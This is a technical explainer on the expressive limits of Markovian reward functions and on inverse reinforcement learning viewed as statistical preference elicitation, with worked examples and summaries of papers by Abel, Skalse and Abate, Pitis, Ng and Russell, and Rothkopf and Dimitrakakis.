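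Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of specification includes tasks that no reward function can express. They use two counterexamples, which Bowling and colleagues call "steady state" and "entailment".

In the steady-state example, Bob starts in the left-hand state and never reaches the right-hand one. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. A policy that takes action 2 in both states behaves identically, so it has the same value under any reward function. Alice's preference violates Bowling and colleagues' assumption that policies matter only through the histories they produce, and Pitis's axiom about unrealisable actions. It seems reasonable to reject this preference. If Alice cares what Bob would do on the right because he might start there, she can include that chance in the model. A reward of 1 for each correct action then makes her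 policy the only optimal one.

In the entailment example, Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state. Suppose the process starts on the left and alternates between the two states whatever Bob does. If l(a) is the reward for action a on the left and r(b) is the reward for action b on the right, the value of the policy is

V(a, b) = [l(a) + γ r(b)] / (1 − γ²)

Whatever the rewards are, this implies that

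V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

The two acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones. The same equation holds for the returns of two-step trajectories.

Alice prefers action 2 on the right if Bob took action 1 on the left, and action 1 on the right if he took action 2. This violates temporal γ-indifference, an axiom under which a step can shrink the difference in value between two continuations but can't reverse it.

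Alice's preference isn't irrational. She can express it by adding Bob's last action to the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever he switches actions. This raises the number of states from two to five, including a starting state with no previous action. Similarly, a preference that a robot always move in the same direction across a grid can be expressed by adding its last direction to the state, since its position alone isn't enough. But if a preference depends on the whole history, the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of that history.

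### Testing whether a task is expressible

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. For each policy, it computes how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The policy's value is the sum of ρ(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in the rewards, so the designer's requirements form a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

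For a set of acceptable policies, the program requires them all to have the same value and to beat every "fringe" policy by at least ε. A fringe policy is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. The program maximizes ε, and the task is expressible exactly when ε can be positive. In the entailment example, the fringe consists of the two policies that repeat the same action. The equation above makes their average value equal to that of the acceptable policies, so ε can't exceed zero.

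The program can leave out the other unacceptable policies. One can make any policy optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. An unacceptable policy that becomes acceptable along the way must first become a fringe policy, so it can't have started out better than every fringe policy.

Abel and colleagues ran this test on randomly chosen sets of policies, with 200 sets per setting. Most of the processes had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell when the sets contained more policies or less similar ones, and was higher under the weaker criterion. They warn that these trends may depend on the processes they chose. Random sets of policies also may not resemble people's actual goals, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often those goals are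 inexpressible.

They also designed a reward for two very cautious policies in a grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slip sideways. Next to the fire, these policies move at right angles to the direction they need to go and rely on slips to make progress. With the designed reward, a learning program quickly found one of the two policies, but with the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

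The test can cover several environments, but a task may be expressible in each of them separately and not in all of them together. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and Alice wants action 1 in A and action 2 in B. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so the agent ends up staying in A. In a second environment the effects of the actions are reversed, so it ends up staying in B. A reward that depends only on the state can't favour A over B in one environment and B over A in the other. In this example, though, Alice could express the task by rewarding the actions directly.

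### The logarithm of the coins

The coin collector of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis has a utility equal to the logarithm of the number of coins it takes out of the maze. Suppose it has passed the last trap and can either take 2 more coins or accept a gamble with equal chances of 5 more coins or none. If it holds 1 coin, the safe option is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and the gamble is worth ½(ln 6 + ln 1) ≈ 0.90. If it holds 10, the safe option is worth 2.48 and the gamble 2.51, so the agent prefers the gamble.

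If the state records only the agent's location, the expected return from there doesn't depend on how many coins the agent already has. Under any reward function, the agent must then make the same choice however many coins it has. The collector's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but not memorylessness.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order. Then one return must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. No reward function can therefore have a return equal to the logarithm of another return, or to any of the other standard risk-averse transformations. It is easy to see why in a process with one state and two actions that earn 0 and 1. If new rewards p and q replace the 0 and the 1,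 a trajectory with return G gets the new return

p/(1 − γ) + (q − p)G

This is a straight line in G, so it can't be a logarithm.

The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that can't occur in a given environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if each state can be reached in only one way, a designer can choose the final reward to produce any utility. They object that doing so requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward function might not work in other environments.

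A discounted sum can express the collector's preference if the state records the number of coins collected. In a maze with 100 locations and up to 20 coins, this raises the number of states from 100 to 2,100. If γ is below 1, the state must also include the time step, so that the reward at the exit can offset the discounting. The larger state space is manageable for coins, but it grows quickly when utility depends on several running totals. Still, enlarging the state is better than rejecting the preference, which is not obviously irrational.

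### A penalty on variance

An agent can also avoid risk by maximising its expected total minus λ times the variance of that total, for some positive λ. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, the total is always 1. The second plan is better when λ is above 2.

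If the state doesn't record the first reward, the agent can't follow this plan, and no reward function on those states can make it optimal. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference and point out that the designer can enlarge the state.

But enlarging the state only reproduces the best plan, and the agent's preferences still violate independence. With λ = 3, a total of 1 for certain is worth 1, and a coin toss between 1 and 2 is worth 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the agent prefers the certain total. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent gets 2 whatever it chooses. The certain option becomes a coin toss between 1 and 2, worth 0.75. The original coin toss becomes a 25% chance of 1 and a 75% chance of 2, worth about 1.19. The preference reverses, which can't happen if the agent maximises an expected utility.

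The agent will also abandon its plan if it applies the same rule again after receiving a 1. No uncertainty remains at that point, so it takes another 1 instead of the planned 0. This inconsistency is a good reason not to treat the variance penalty as a standard of rationality. An agent that wants to avoid risk can stay consistent by maximising a utility such as the logarithm.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) states that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. It cites the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the axiom. Independence does rule out the variance penalty, but not every form of risk aversion, since the coin collector is risk-averse and satisfies independence.

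### Constraints on expected totals

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected sum of one reward while keeping the expected sum of another above some limit. For example, a taxi might maximise its earnings provided that its expected safety score is at least zero. It can choose from three routes:

| Route | Earnings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −1 |
| Normal | 2 | 0 |
| Slow | 0 | 1 |

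The taxi prefers the normal route to the fast one because the fast one breaks the constraint. Now suppose a road closure has a 50% chance of forcing it onto the slow route. If it plans to take the normal route when the road stays open, it expects to earn 1. If it plans to take the fast route instead, it expects to earn 5 with a safety score of exactly zero, which the constraint allows, so it now prefers the fast route. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example, with two actions and four histories, to show that constrained preferences can violate independence.

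The taxi's preferences also violate continuity. The taxi prefers the normal route to the slow one, and the slow one to the fast one, so continuity requires some lottery between the normal and fast routes to be exactly as good as the slow route. No such lottery exists, because any chance of the fast route breaks the constraint and makes the lottery worse than the slow route, while the normal route for certain is better than the slow route.

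The designer might try to replace the constraint with a reward equal to the taxi's earnings plus w times its safety score. The best plan that satisfies the constraint is to take the fast and slow routes half the time each, for an average of 5. But the taxi always takes the fast route if w is below 5 and never takes it if w is above 5. If w is exactly 5, the taxi is indifferent between the half-and-half plan and always taking the fast route.

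A larger state doesn't help, because whether the fast route is acceptable depends on what would have happened if the road had been closed, which no record of actual events contains. If the taxi checks the constraint again once it learns that the road is open, it changes its plan and takes the normal route. Bowling and colleagues think that this kind of inconsistency is much harder to defend than a violation of independence. A designer who wants to limit the safety score of each trip can add the score so far to the state and give a large penalty for exceeding the limit.

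### Several objectives at once

Skalse and Abate consider agents with several reward functions, each of which gives a policy its own expected return. They examine four ways to combine these returns:

- Compare policies on the most important return and use the next one only to break ties.
- Compare policies on their lowest return.
- Count how many returns reach their targets.
- Maximise one return after another has reached a threshold, as in the taxi example.

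They prove that a single reward function on the same states, with the same discount factor, can reproduce a ranking of all policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the original returns. The four rules meet this condition only in special cases, such as when only one of the rewards matters.

Suppose a machine can give one unit to Ann or Ben at each step, and must maximise the lower of their expected returns. Choosing at random is better than always favouring Ann or always favouring Ben. With a single reward function, the value of the random policy lies between the values of the other two, so it can't exceed both. The preference violates independence, because a mixture of two equally good policies is better than either. A strict order of priority among the returns violates continuity, because no gain in the less important return can make up for any loss in the more important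 one.

Skalse and Abate compare their result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It says that if each member of a group and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Accepting these conditions means giving up the rule about the worst-off person, so someone who cares strongly about equality may prefer to give up the expected utility axioms for the group.

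It also matters whether the machine's preference is over expected returns or over what people actually receive. If the utility of a trajectory is the smaller of Ann's and Ben's totals, the preference is consistent with expected utility. The state must then record how much each person has received, and the machine should choose whom to favour based on those amounts.

Skalse and Abate require a reward function to rank all policies as the objective does. This is a strong requirement, but like Pitis, they want a reward function to be reliable for imperfect policies too. They also point out that a program can learn to pursue an objective that no single reward function expresses. Researchers have already written algorithms that do this for strict priorities and for constraints.

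### What the agent could have done

Some instructions concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. For example, a robot might have to remain able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. The reward for a step in a modal task depends on the transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

Suppose a storeroom door opens from both sides in one building but locks behind the robot in another. Entering the storeroom is harmless in the first building but breaks the instruction in the second. An ordinary reward function gives the same reward for entering in either case, so it can't express the instruction in both buildings.

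For any one building, an ordinary reward function is enough, because the designer can list the places from which the robot can't return and penalise entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that such a translation exists for every modal task in a known environment. They also prove that no single translation works in all environments unless the dependence on the transition probabilities does not affect how policies rank. They object that making the list takes a lot of work and requires a model of the environment, while reinforcement learning is often meant for acting in an unknown one.

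This limitation comes from requiring rewards to depend only on what happens, not from irrational preferences or discounting. It matters mainly when a reward function has to work in a new environment. Skalse and Abate suggest that modal instructions may then be safer. For example, if a robot trains in an imperfect simulation, telling it to avoid states that could quickly lead to danger leaves more room for error than telling it to avoid only the dangerous states.

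### Two people with different discount factors

Suppose a household robot serves Alice, who has a discount factor of 0.9, and Bob, who has a discount factor of 0.5. If it gives them equal weight, the average weights on rewards now, one step away and two steps away are

1, (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53

The ratios between successive weights are 0.7 and about 0.757, so no single γ fits. Each person is time-consistent, but the average isn't, because the ratio changes with the delay.

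Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how much damage this can do. An agent can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. Work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
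| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent decides to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and makes the same decision, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis shows that Harsanyi's theorem requires a weighted sum here too, so the agent can't easily avoid adding the totals. He then proves that if the discount factors may differ and every individual's preferences must count, no general method of combining preferences can satisfy all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, dynamic consistency and Harsanyi's indifference condition.

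Suppose two plans are equally good for Alice but differ by 10 for Bob. With equal weights, they differ by 5 for the robot. Evaluated one step earlier, the difference is 5 for Bob and 2.5 for the robot, so the robot must discount that step by 0.5. If the plans differ only for Alice, the same reasoning gives 0.9. One step can't have both discount factors, so letting γ vary with the state and action, as Pitis proposed in 2019, doesn't help.

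Pitis solves this by enlarging the state, which adds one parameter per objective. In the work and play example, the state only needs to record the date. The agent can then use a discount factor of 0.9 for everything and multiply the reward for play by (5/9)ᵗ at date t. Play earns 0.50 today, 0.28 tomorrow and 0.15 the day after, while work always earns 0.30. The agent therefore plays once and then works forever, as planned.

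The less patient party's loss of influence is harder to accept. After five steps, play counts for only about 5% as much relative to work as it did at the start. A robot that combined Alice's and Bob's interests this way would eventually serve Alice almost exclusively. Pitis also proposes historical discounting, which gives up some consistency to treat different generations more fairly. Another option would be to impose one correct discount factor on everyone, if there were such a thing, but that would override at least one person's preferences.

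### The dispute over scalar reward

In "Reward Is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They claim that a scalar reward, a single number at each step, can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that weighted sums leave out some reasonable compromises. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the third option scores 4 and one of the other two scores at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects the third. This objection is weak if only expected scores matter, because a coin toss between the first two options gives (5, 5) on average. But someone who needs some of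 both objectives in every outcome has a good reason to choose (4, 4). A scalar utility can represent that preference, as long as it isn't a weighted sum.

Silver and his co-authors prefer scalar reward partly because they think a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that scalar reward is the special case, since a scalar is a list of rewards with only one entry. They add that an agent that has learned about each reward separately can adapt quickly when its priorities change, whereas an agent that has seen only the sum can't tell which part came from which objective.

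Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is less convincing. They note that animals have separate drives for food, water and social contact, and that even salt intake involves several bodily signals. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days, and they conclude that one reward signal couldn't combine these drives. But if the state records how hungry and how badly hurt the animal is, a single reward function can make the priority depend on both. Evidence that animals have several signals doesn't show that their choices violate any of the axioms.

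In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues take a more moderate position. They accept reward as a useful way to express goals but want researchers to notice what it excludes and consider alternatives. Their main example is the incomparability of values. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that there may be no fact about whether happiness is better than justice, just as a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. Such incomparability violates completeness, which a ranking by return always satisfies because returns are numbers, so for any two, either one is higher or they are equal.

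Treating incomparable options as equally good doesn't solve the problem. If two careers were exactly equal, a small pay rise in one would make that career better, but a person who can't compare them may still be undecided after the rise. Adding information to the state doesn't help either, because the person may know everything relevant about both careers.

A person's choice alone doesn't show that they had a preference, even if a reward function can describe whatever they choose. Someone who has to pick a career without being able to compare the options can make the same choice as someone who prefers that career.

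## Inferring rewards from demonstrations as preference elicitation

An observer who assumes that an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards can learn a lot about its preferences from its actions, although a choice doesn't always reveal a preference. In an MDP, each action starts a gamble over possible futures, so an agent that picks one action over another is choosing between gambles, much as a person does when answering questions in classical preference elicitation. IRL uses these choices to estimate the agent's rewards.

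### Choices between gambles over futures

Suppose an agent can stay where it is or go through a door that leads to the best possible outcome with a 70% chance and to the worst otherwise. If the agent goes through the door, it values staying at no more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. An interviewer could then vary the 70% until the agent is indifferent, but someone who only watches is limited to the gambles that the environment contains. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis therefore set aside the question of which choices to offer, although they consider it important for designing experiments.

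If each sequence of states and actions could have any utility, a choice between two gambles would give no information about sequences that appear in neither. A process with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has 40²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10³², possible sequences, so a few such choices would reveal very little. Under the discounted-sum assumption, every choice constrains the same 40 rewards and γ, so an agent's behaviour in one part of the environment helps to predict its behaviour in another.

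If the observer knows γ and what the agent will do later, expected returns are linear in the rewards, so a preference for one action over another is a linear inequality. But the agent's later behaviour depends on the rewards the observer is trying to find. An observer who has seen the agent's whole policy can avoid this problem. Otherwise, the usual approach is to guess the rewards, work out how an agent with those rewards would behave, and compare this with what the real agent did.

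Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of inferred rewards. In reward learning, the observer wants to know the rewards themselves, as in preference elicitation or when a poker program models its opponent. In apprenticeship learning, the observer wants to perform the agent's task. Copying the agent's actions might be enough, but a reward function lets the observer compute a new policy when the environment changes.

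### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start from an observer who knows the agent's whole policy and assumes that it is optimal. Their rewards depend only on the state. To keep the notation simple, number the actions in each state so that the policy always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ the matrix under another action a. The policy is optimal exactly when the following inequality holds in every state, for every a:

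(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The terms have the following meanings:

- R is the list of rewards, one for each state.
- (I − γP₁)⁻¹ equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, where I is the identity matrix. The n-th power of P₁ contains the probabilities of where the agent will be after n steps, so multiplying the whole series by R gives the value of each state under the policy.
- P₁ − Pₐ takes the average value of the next state after action 1 and subtracts the average after action a.

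Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the inequality from the Bellman equation. An optimal action must have the highest Q-value, and the immediate reward drops out of the comparison because it is the same for every action in a given state. The discounted-sum assumption makes the values linear in R, and a γ below 1 ensures that the series converges.

In the two-reward example, let x be the early reward and y the late one, and suppose the agent waits. If each reward belongs to the state in which the agent collects it, the inequality becomes γ²y − x ≥ 0. At γ = 0.9, x can be at most 0.81y. The rewards 5 and 10 satisfy this condition, but so do 0 and 0. If all rewards are zero, every state has a value of zero, so all actions tie and the inequality holds for any policy in any environment. Requiring the observed policy to be strictly better than the alternatives excludes all-zero rewards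 but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero, because multiplying acceptable rewards by any positive number gives other acceptable rewards.

Ng and Russell therefore use a linear program to select one solution. It finds the rewards that maximise the gap between the value of the observed action and that of the next best action, summed over all states. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a limit Rmax on the size of each reward stops the gap from growing indefinitely, and a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards favours solutions in which most rewards are zero.

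If x and y are the only unknown rewards in the example, the program maximises

0.81y − x − λ(|x| + |y|)

For λ below 0.81, it sets y to Rmax and x to −Rmax. For λ between 0.81 and 1, it sets y to 0 and x to −Rmax, so the agent would wait only because it dislikes the early reward. For λ above 1, it sets both to zero. None of these answers is close to 5 and 10. Ng and Russell call their selection rules heuristics. The rules pick a reward function with large gaps and few nonzero rewards from the many that fit equally well, without any evidence that the agent has those rewards.

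Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis add two practical objections. The program needs a good estimate of the policy in every state, which is hard to get for states that the agent rarely visits. And in some MDPs there is no gap to maximise, because every action has an alternative that is exactly as good. Ng and Russell's third algorithm partly addresses the first problem, since it needs only a sample of trajectories.

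### Matching features

An observer who wants to perform a task well may not need to find the true rewards. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, a preference for the middle lane and much else, and few drivers could write down the exact weights. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w lists their unknown weights. The value of a policy is then

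E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

They call μ(π) the policy's feature expectations, meaning the discounted amount of each feature the policy can expect to collect. If the two rewards in the example are the features, taking has feature expectations of (1, 0) and waiting has (0, 0.81) at γ = 0.9. With weights of 5 and 10, the values are 5 and 8.1 as before.

If two policies have feature expectations within a distance ε, their values differ by at most ε for every set of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The observer can therefore match the expert's performance by matching the expert's feature expectations, without knowing the weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts a list with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds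 it to the list, and repeats the search until the margin is at most ε. A suitable random mixture of the policies on the list then performs almost as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng stress that the weights found along the way may not be the expert's.

The bound on the tail of a discounted sum lets the observer estimate the expert's feature expectations from trajectories of finite length. But the number of trajectories needed to guarantee a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that number by 100.

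Policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every set of weights. A policy that exactly matches the expert's feature expectations therefore has the same value as the expert's policy, a value that reflects both the expert's skill and its mistakes.

Many different patterns of behaviour can match the expert's features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) chooses the most random one, the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy. If the transitions are deterministic, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(w · f), where f is the total amount of each feature along it. The exponent is the undiscounted return of a finite trajectory. Under this model, the agent in the two-reward example waits 99.3% of the time, compared with 95.7% for a Boltzmann-rational agent with γ = 0.9 and β = 1.

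The two models can disagree even without discounting. Suppose the left branch of a fork is a single route, the right branch forks again into two routes, and all three routes have the same return. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann-rational agent is indifferent at the first fork, so it goes left half the time and takes each of the right-hand routes a quarter of the time. An observer who sees all three routes used equally often would infer equal returns if they assume the maximum-entropy model, but higher returns on the right if they assume Boltzmann rationality.

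Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to driving records. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, its predictions matched 78.8% of the drivers' routes, compared with 77.3% for a model that assigns probabilities to one action at a time, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time alone. Inferring preferences therefore improved the predictions, but the choice between the two probabilistic models made little difference.

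A later version, maximum causal entropy, is designed for environments where outcomes depend partly on chance. It randomises only over the agent's choices, which can depend on what has already happened but not on future chance events. Gleave and Toyer described it in 2022 as the most popular formulation of IRL. It works with either a finite horizon or discounted rewards that continue forever.

### What one observed choice reveals

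Bayesian methods assign a probability to each possible reward function instead of selecting one. The observer starts with a prior, the probabilities before any observation, and updates it to a posterior, the probabilities afterwards. In the two-reward example, this update can be calculated by hand.

Suppose the observer knows that the early reward is 5, that γ is 0.9, and that the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The late reward is either 10 or 4, and the observer considers these equally likely. If it is 10, waiting has a Q-value of 8.1 and the agent waits with probability

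e^8.1 / (e^8.1 + e^5) ≈ 0.957

If the late reward is 4, waiting has a Q-value of 3.24 and the probability is

e^3.24 / (e^3.24 + e^5) ≈ 0.147

Now the observer sees the agent wait once. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the late reward is 10 becomes

(0.5 × 0.957) / (0.5 × 0.957 + 0.5 × 0.147) ≈ 0.87

A second wait would raise the probability that the late reward is 10 to about 0.98. If the agent took the 5 on the second occasion instead, the probability would fall to 0.25. Taking the 5 is stronger evidence than waiting because wrongly taking it is a bigger mistake than wrongly waiting. The agent loses 3.1 by taking the 5 when the late reward is 10, and 1.76 by waiting when the late reward is 4. If the model assumed that the agent never makes mistakes, the probability would be 1 after the first wait, and taking the 5 on the second occasion would be impossible.

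The observer may not know how reliable the agent is. With β = 0.1, the agent waits with probability 0.577 if the late reward is 10 and 0.456 if it is 4, so seeing it wait once raises the probability that the late reward is 10 to only 0.56. If the observer considers β = 1 and β = 0.1 equally likely, the average probabilities of waiting are 0.767 and 0.301, and the posterior probability that the late reward is 10 is 0.72.

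An observer can estimate the discount factor in the same way. If the rewards are known to be 5 and 10, and γ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6, seeing the agent wait once raises the probability that γ is 0.9 to about 0.83.

### A general statistical model

In their 2011 paper, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis generalise this calculation to unknown rewards in every state. They treat IRL as a problem of statistical preference elicitation, and keep the assumption about the agent's utility separate from the assumption about how it behaves. Their Assumption 1 gives the utility at time t as

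Uₜ = Σ γᵏ rₖ, where the sum runs from k = t to infinity and γ is between 0 and 1, inclusive

The weights in this formula depend on the absolute date k, not on the delay k − t. This multiplies the Q-values at date t by γᵗ, which doesn't change which action is best when γ is above 0 but would affect an agent that makes random mistakes. In the two-reward example, the gap between the Q-values is 3.1 at date 0. If the agent faced the same choice at date 20, the gap would be 0.38, and the agent would wait 59% of the time instead of 96%. Its behaviour would become more random as time passed. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assume a policy that doesn't change with time, so the Q-values in their behavioural model only make sense if discounting starts at the current step.

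Their formula also allows γ = 1, which Ramachandran and Amir exclude, as do Abbeel and Ng. With γ = 1, if an agent can keep earning rewards forever, the Q-values of several actions may all be infinite, in which case the behavioural model gives no probabilities.

The statistical model has two priors. The first, ξ, is a probability distribution over reward functions. The second, ψ, gives a distribution over policies for each reward function, and so describes how an agent with given rewards might behave. In the model, the agent's reward function comes from ξ, its policy comes from ψ given that reward function, and its actions come from the policy. The observer knows the environment and sees a sequence of states s₁, …, s_T and actions a₁, …, a_T. The posterior probability of a reward function ρ is then proportional to

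ξ(ρ) × the average over policies π, weighted by ψ(π | ρ), of π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_T | s_T)

A reward function gains probability if an agent with those rewards would have been likely to act as this agent did. The transition probabilities cancel out of the formula because they are the same for every reward function, but the observer still needs them to calculate how an agent with given rewards would behave.

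For ψ, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use the softmax policy, which makes the agent Boltzmann-rational. The rewards and β determine the policy, so a prior on policies only requires a prior on β. They use a gamma distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. Averaging over policies then means averaging over β, as in the calculation that gave 0.72. They note that other behavioural models would fit the same framework.

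### Two ways to sample from the posterior

The average has no simple formula in a realistic problem, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis estimate the posterior by sampling. Their first method, MH, is a Metropolis–Hastings sampler. It moves from one candidate to another in such a way that, in the long run, it spends more time on more probable candidates. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function and a value of β from their priors.
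2. Solve the MDP for these rewards and compute the softmax policy.
3. Compute the probability of the observed actions under this policy.
4. Move to the new candidate if this probability is higher than the current candidate's. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

In the example with β = 1, the sampler always moves when it is at 4 and draws 10. When it is at 10 and draws 4, it moves with probability 0.147/0.957, or about 0.15. Over a long run it spends 87% of its time at 10, which is the posterior probability. (The printed algorithm also divides by the prior densities in the third step. This looks like a slip, since the proposals already come from the prior and a further division would cancel its effect.)

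Their second method, G-MH, also estimates the sequence of rewards that the agent received. It alternates between sampling a reward function given a reward sequence and sampling a new reward sequence given that function. This is convenient when each action gives a reward of either 1 or 0, with an unknown probability of giving 1. Suppose all values of that probability are equally likely at first, and the sampled sequence contains three rewards of 1 in four attempts. The updated distribution then has a mean of 4/6, or about 0.67, and needs no further computation. The method is useful when the reward sequence itself is of interest, as in an animal experiment, but it requires a strong assumption about how rewards vary from one occasion to the next.

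### Doing better than the demonstrator

An observer who has estimated the rewards can compute the best policy under those rewards. If the agent's lapses are mistakes, this policy can serve the agent's preferences better than the agent does. In the example with a late reward of 10, an agent with β = 0.1 waits only 58% of the time and has an average return of about 6.8. An observer who concludes that waiting is better will always wait and get a return of 8.1.

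Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this on two kinds of simulated environment. In the random MDPs, the agent has four actions in each state, and each action can lead to about a quarter of the states. In the random mazes, walls block up to a quarter of a grid, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7. Each state-action pair gives a reward with a randomly drawn probability. A softmax agent provided one demonstration in each environment, and the results are averages over 100 runs. Both samplers drew 10,000 samples per demonstration, with the first 2,000 used only as burn-in.

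They compared the demonstrator's policy with the policies from five methods: their two samplers, Ng and Russell's linear program, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, and a game-theoretic method by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire. Syed and Schapire's method looks for a policy that does well compared with the demonstrator's under the least favourable feature weights. They measured loss as the difference between the optimal value and the policy's value under the agent's true rewards, summed over all states.

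| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| MH sampler | Lower loss than the demonstrator in all settings, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal |
| G-MH sampler | Sometimes better than the demonstrator, but less consistent than MH |
| Game-theoretic method | Close to the demonstrator, never better |
| Linear program and earlier Bayesian method | No better than the demonstrator on average, and often significantly worse |

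The samplers improved considerably with longer demonstrations, while the other methods gained less. In the random MDPs, the comparison gave the same result for different numbers of states. Reviewers pointed out that a loss that weights all states equally might favour some methods. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replied that the MH sampler's policies were always better than the others, so a different weighting wouldn't have changed the result.

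The experiments show that an observer can recover useful preferences from imperfect behaviour when the behavioural model is correct, but they don't test what happens when it is wrong. The simulated agents followed the softmax rule assumed in the samplers, and their rewards came from the same family of distributions as the prior. The linear program, by contrast, had to treat a fallible demonstrator as optimal. With real people, the observer also has to decide which actions are mistakes, because someone who occasionally takes the 5 for variety would not be better served by a policy that always waits.

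In these experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis estimated only the rewards, not the discount factor γ. They reported promising early results from estimating γ too, but *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, 2023) still described discounting as a neglected part of IRL.

### The earlier Bayesian method

Ramachandran and Amir had introduced the Bayesian approach four years earlier. They also assume that an action is more likely the higher its optimal Q-value, but they make the posterior probability of a reward function R proportional to

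P(R) × exp(β × the sum of Q⋆(s, a) over the observed states and actions)

This leaves out the Q-values of the actions that the agent rejected. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the formula ad hoc and consider it the weakest point of the method. The two-reward example supports their criticism. After one wait, the formula compares e^8.1 with e^3.24 and gives the late reward of 10 a probability of 0.99, instead of the softmax model's 0.87. If the agent takes the 5 instead of waiting, the formula compares e^5 with e^5 and the probability stays at 0.5, whereas the softmax model would lower it to about 0.05. Later descriptions of the method, such as Suresh's *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide by the total over all available actions, which removes the problem.

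Ramachandran and Amir also prove, without relying on this formula, that if an observer is uncertain about the rewards, the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward function. This follows because the discounted sum makes the value of a fixed policy linear in the rewards. After one wait, the average late reward in the example is 0.87 × 10 + 0.13 × 4, or about 9.2. Waiting for it is worth about 7.5, so the observer should wait. The result requires a known γ. Value isn't linear in γ, so an observer who is uncertain about the discount factor can't simply use its average.

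Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the observer knows only the range of the rewards, and a Laplacian prior when most states probably have negligible rewards, since it concentrates probability near zero. With the Laplacian prior, Ng and Russell's linear program gives the most probable reward function, provided the policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it. The program's penalty on absolute rewards has the same form as the logarithm of that prior. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average of the posterior, because the posterior usually has several separate peaks and the highest may not be representative.

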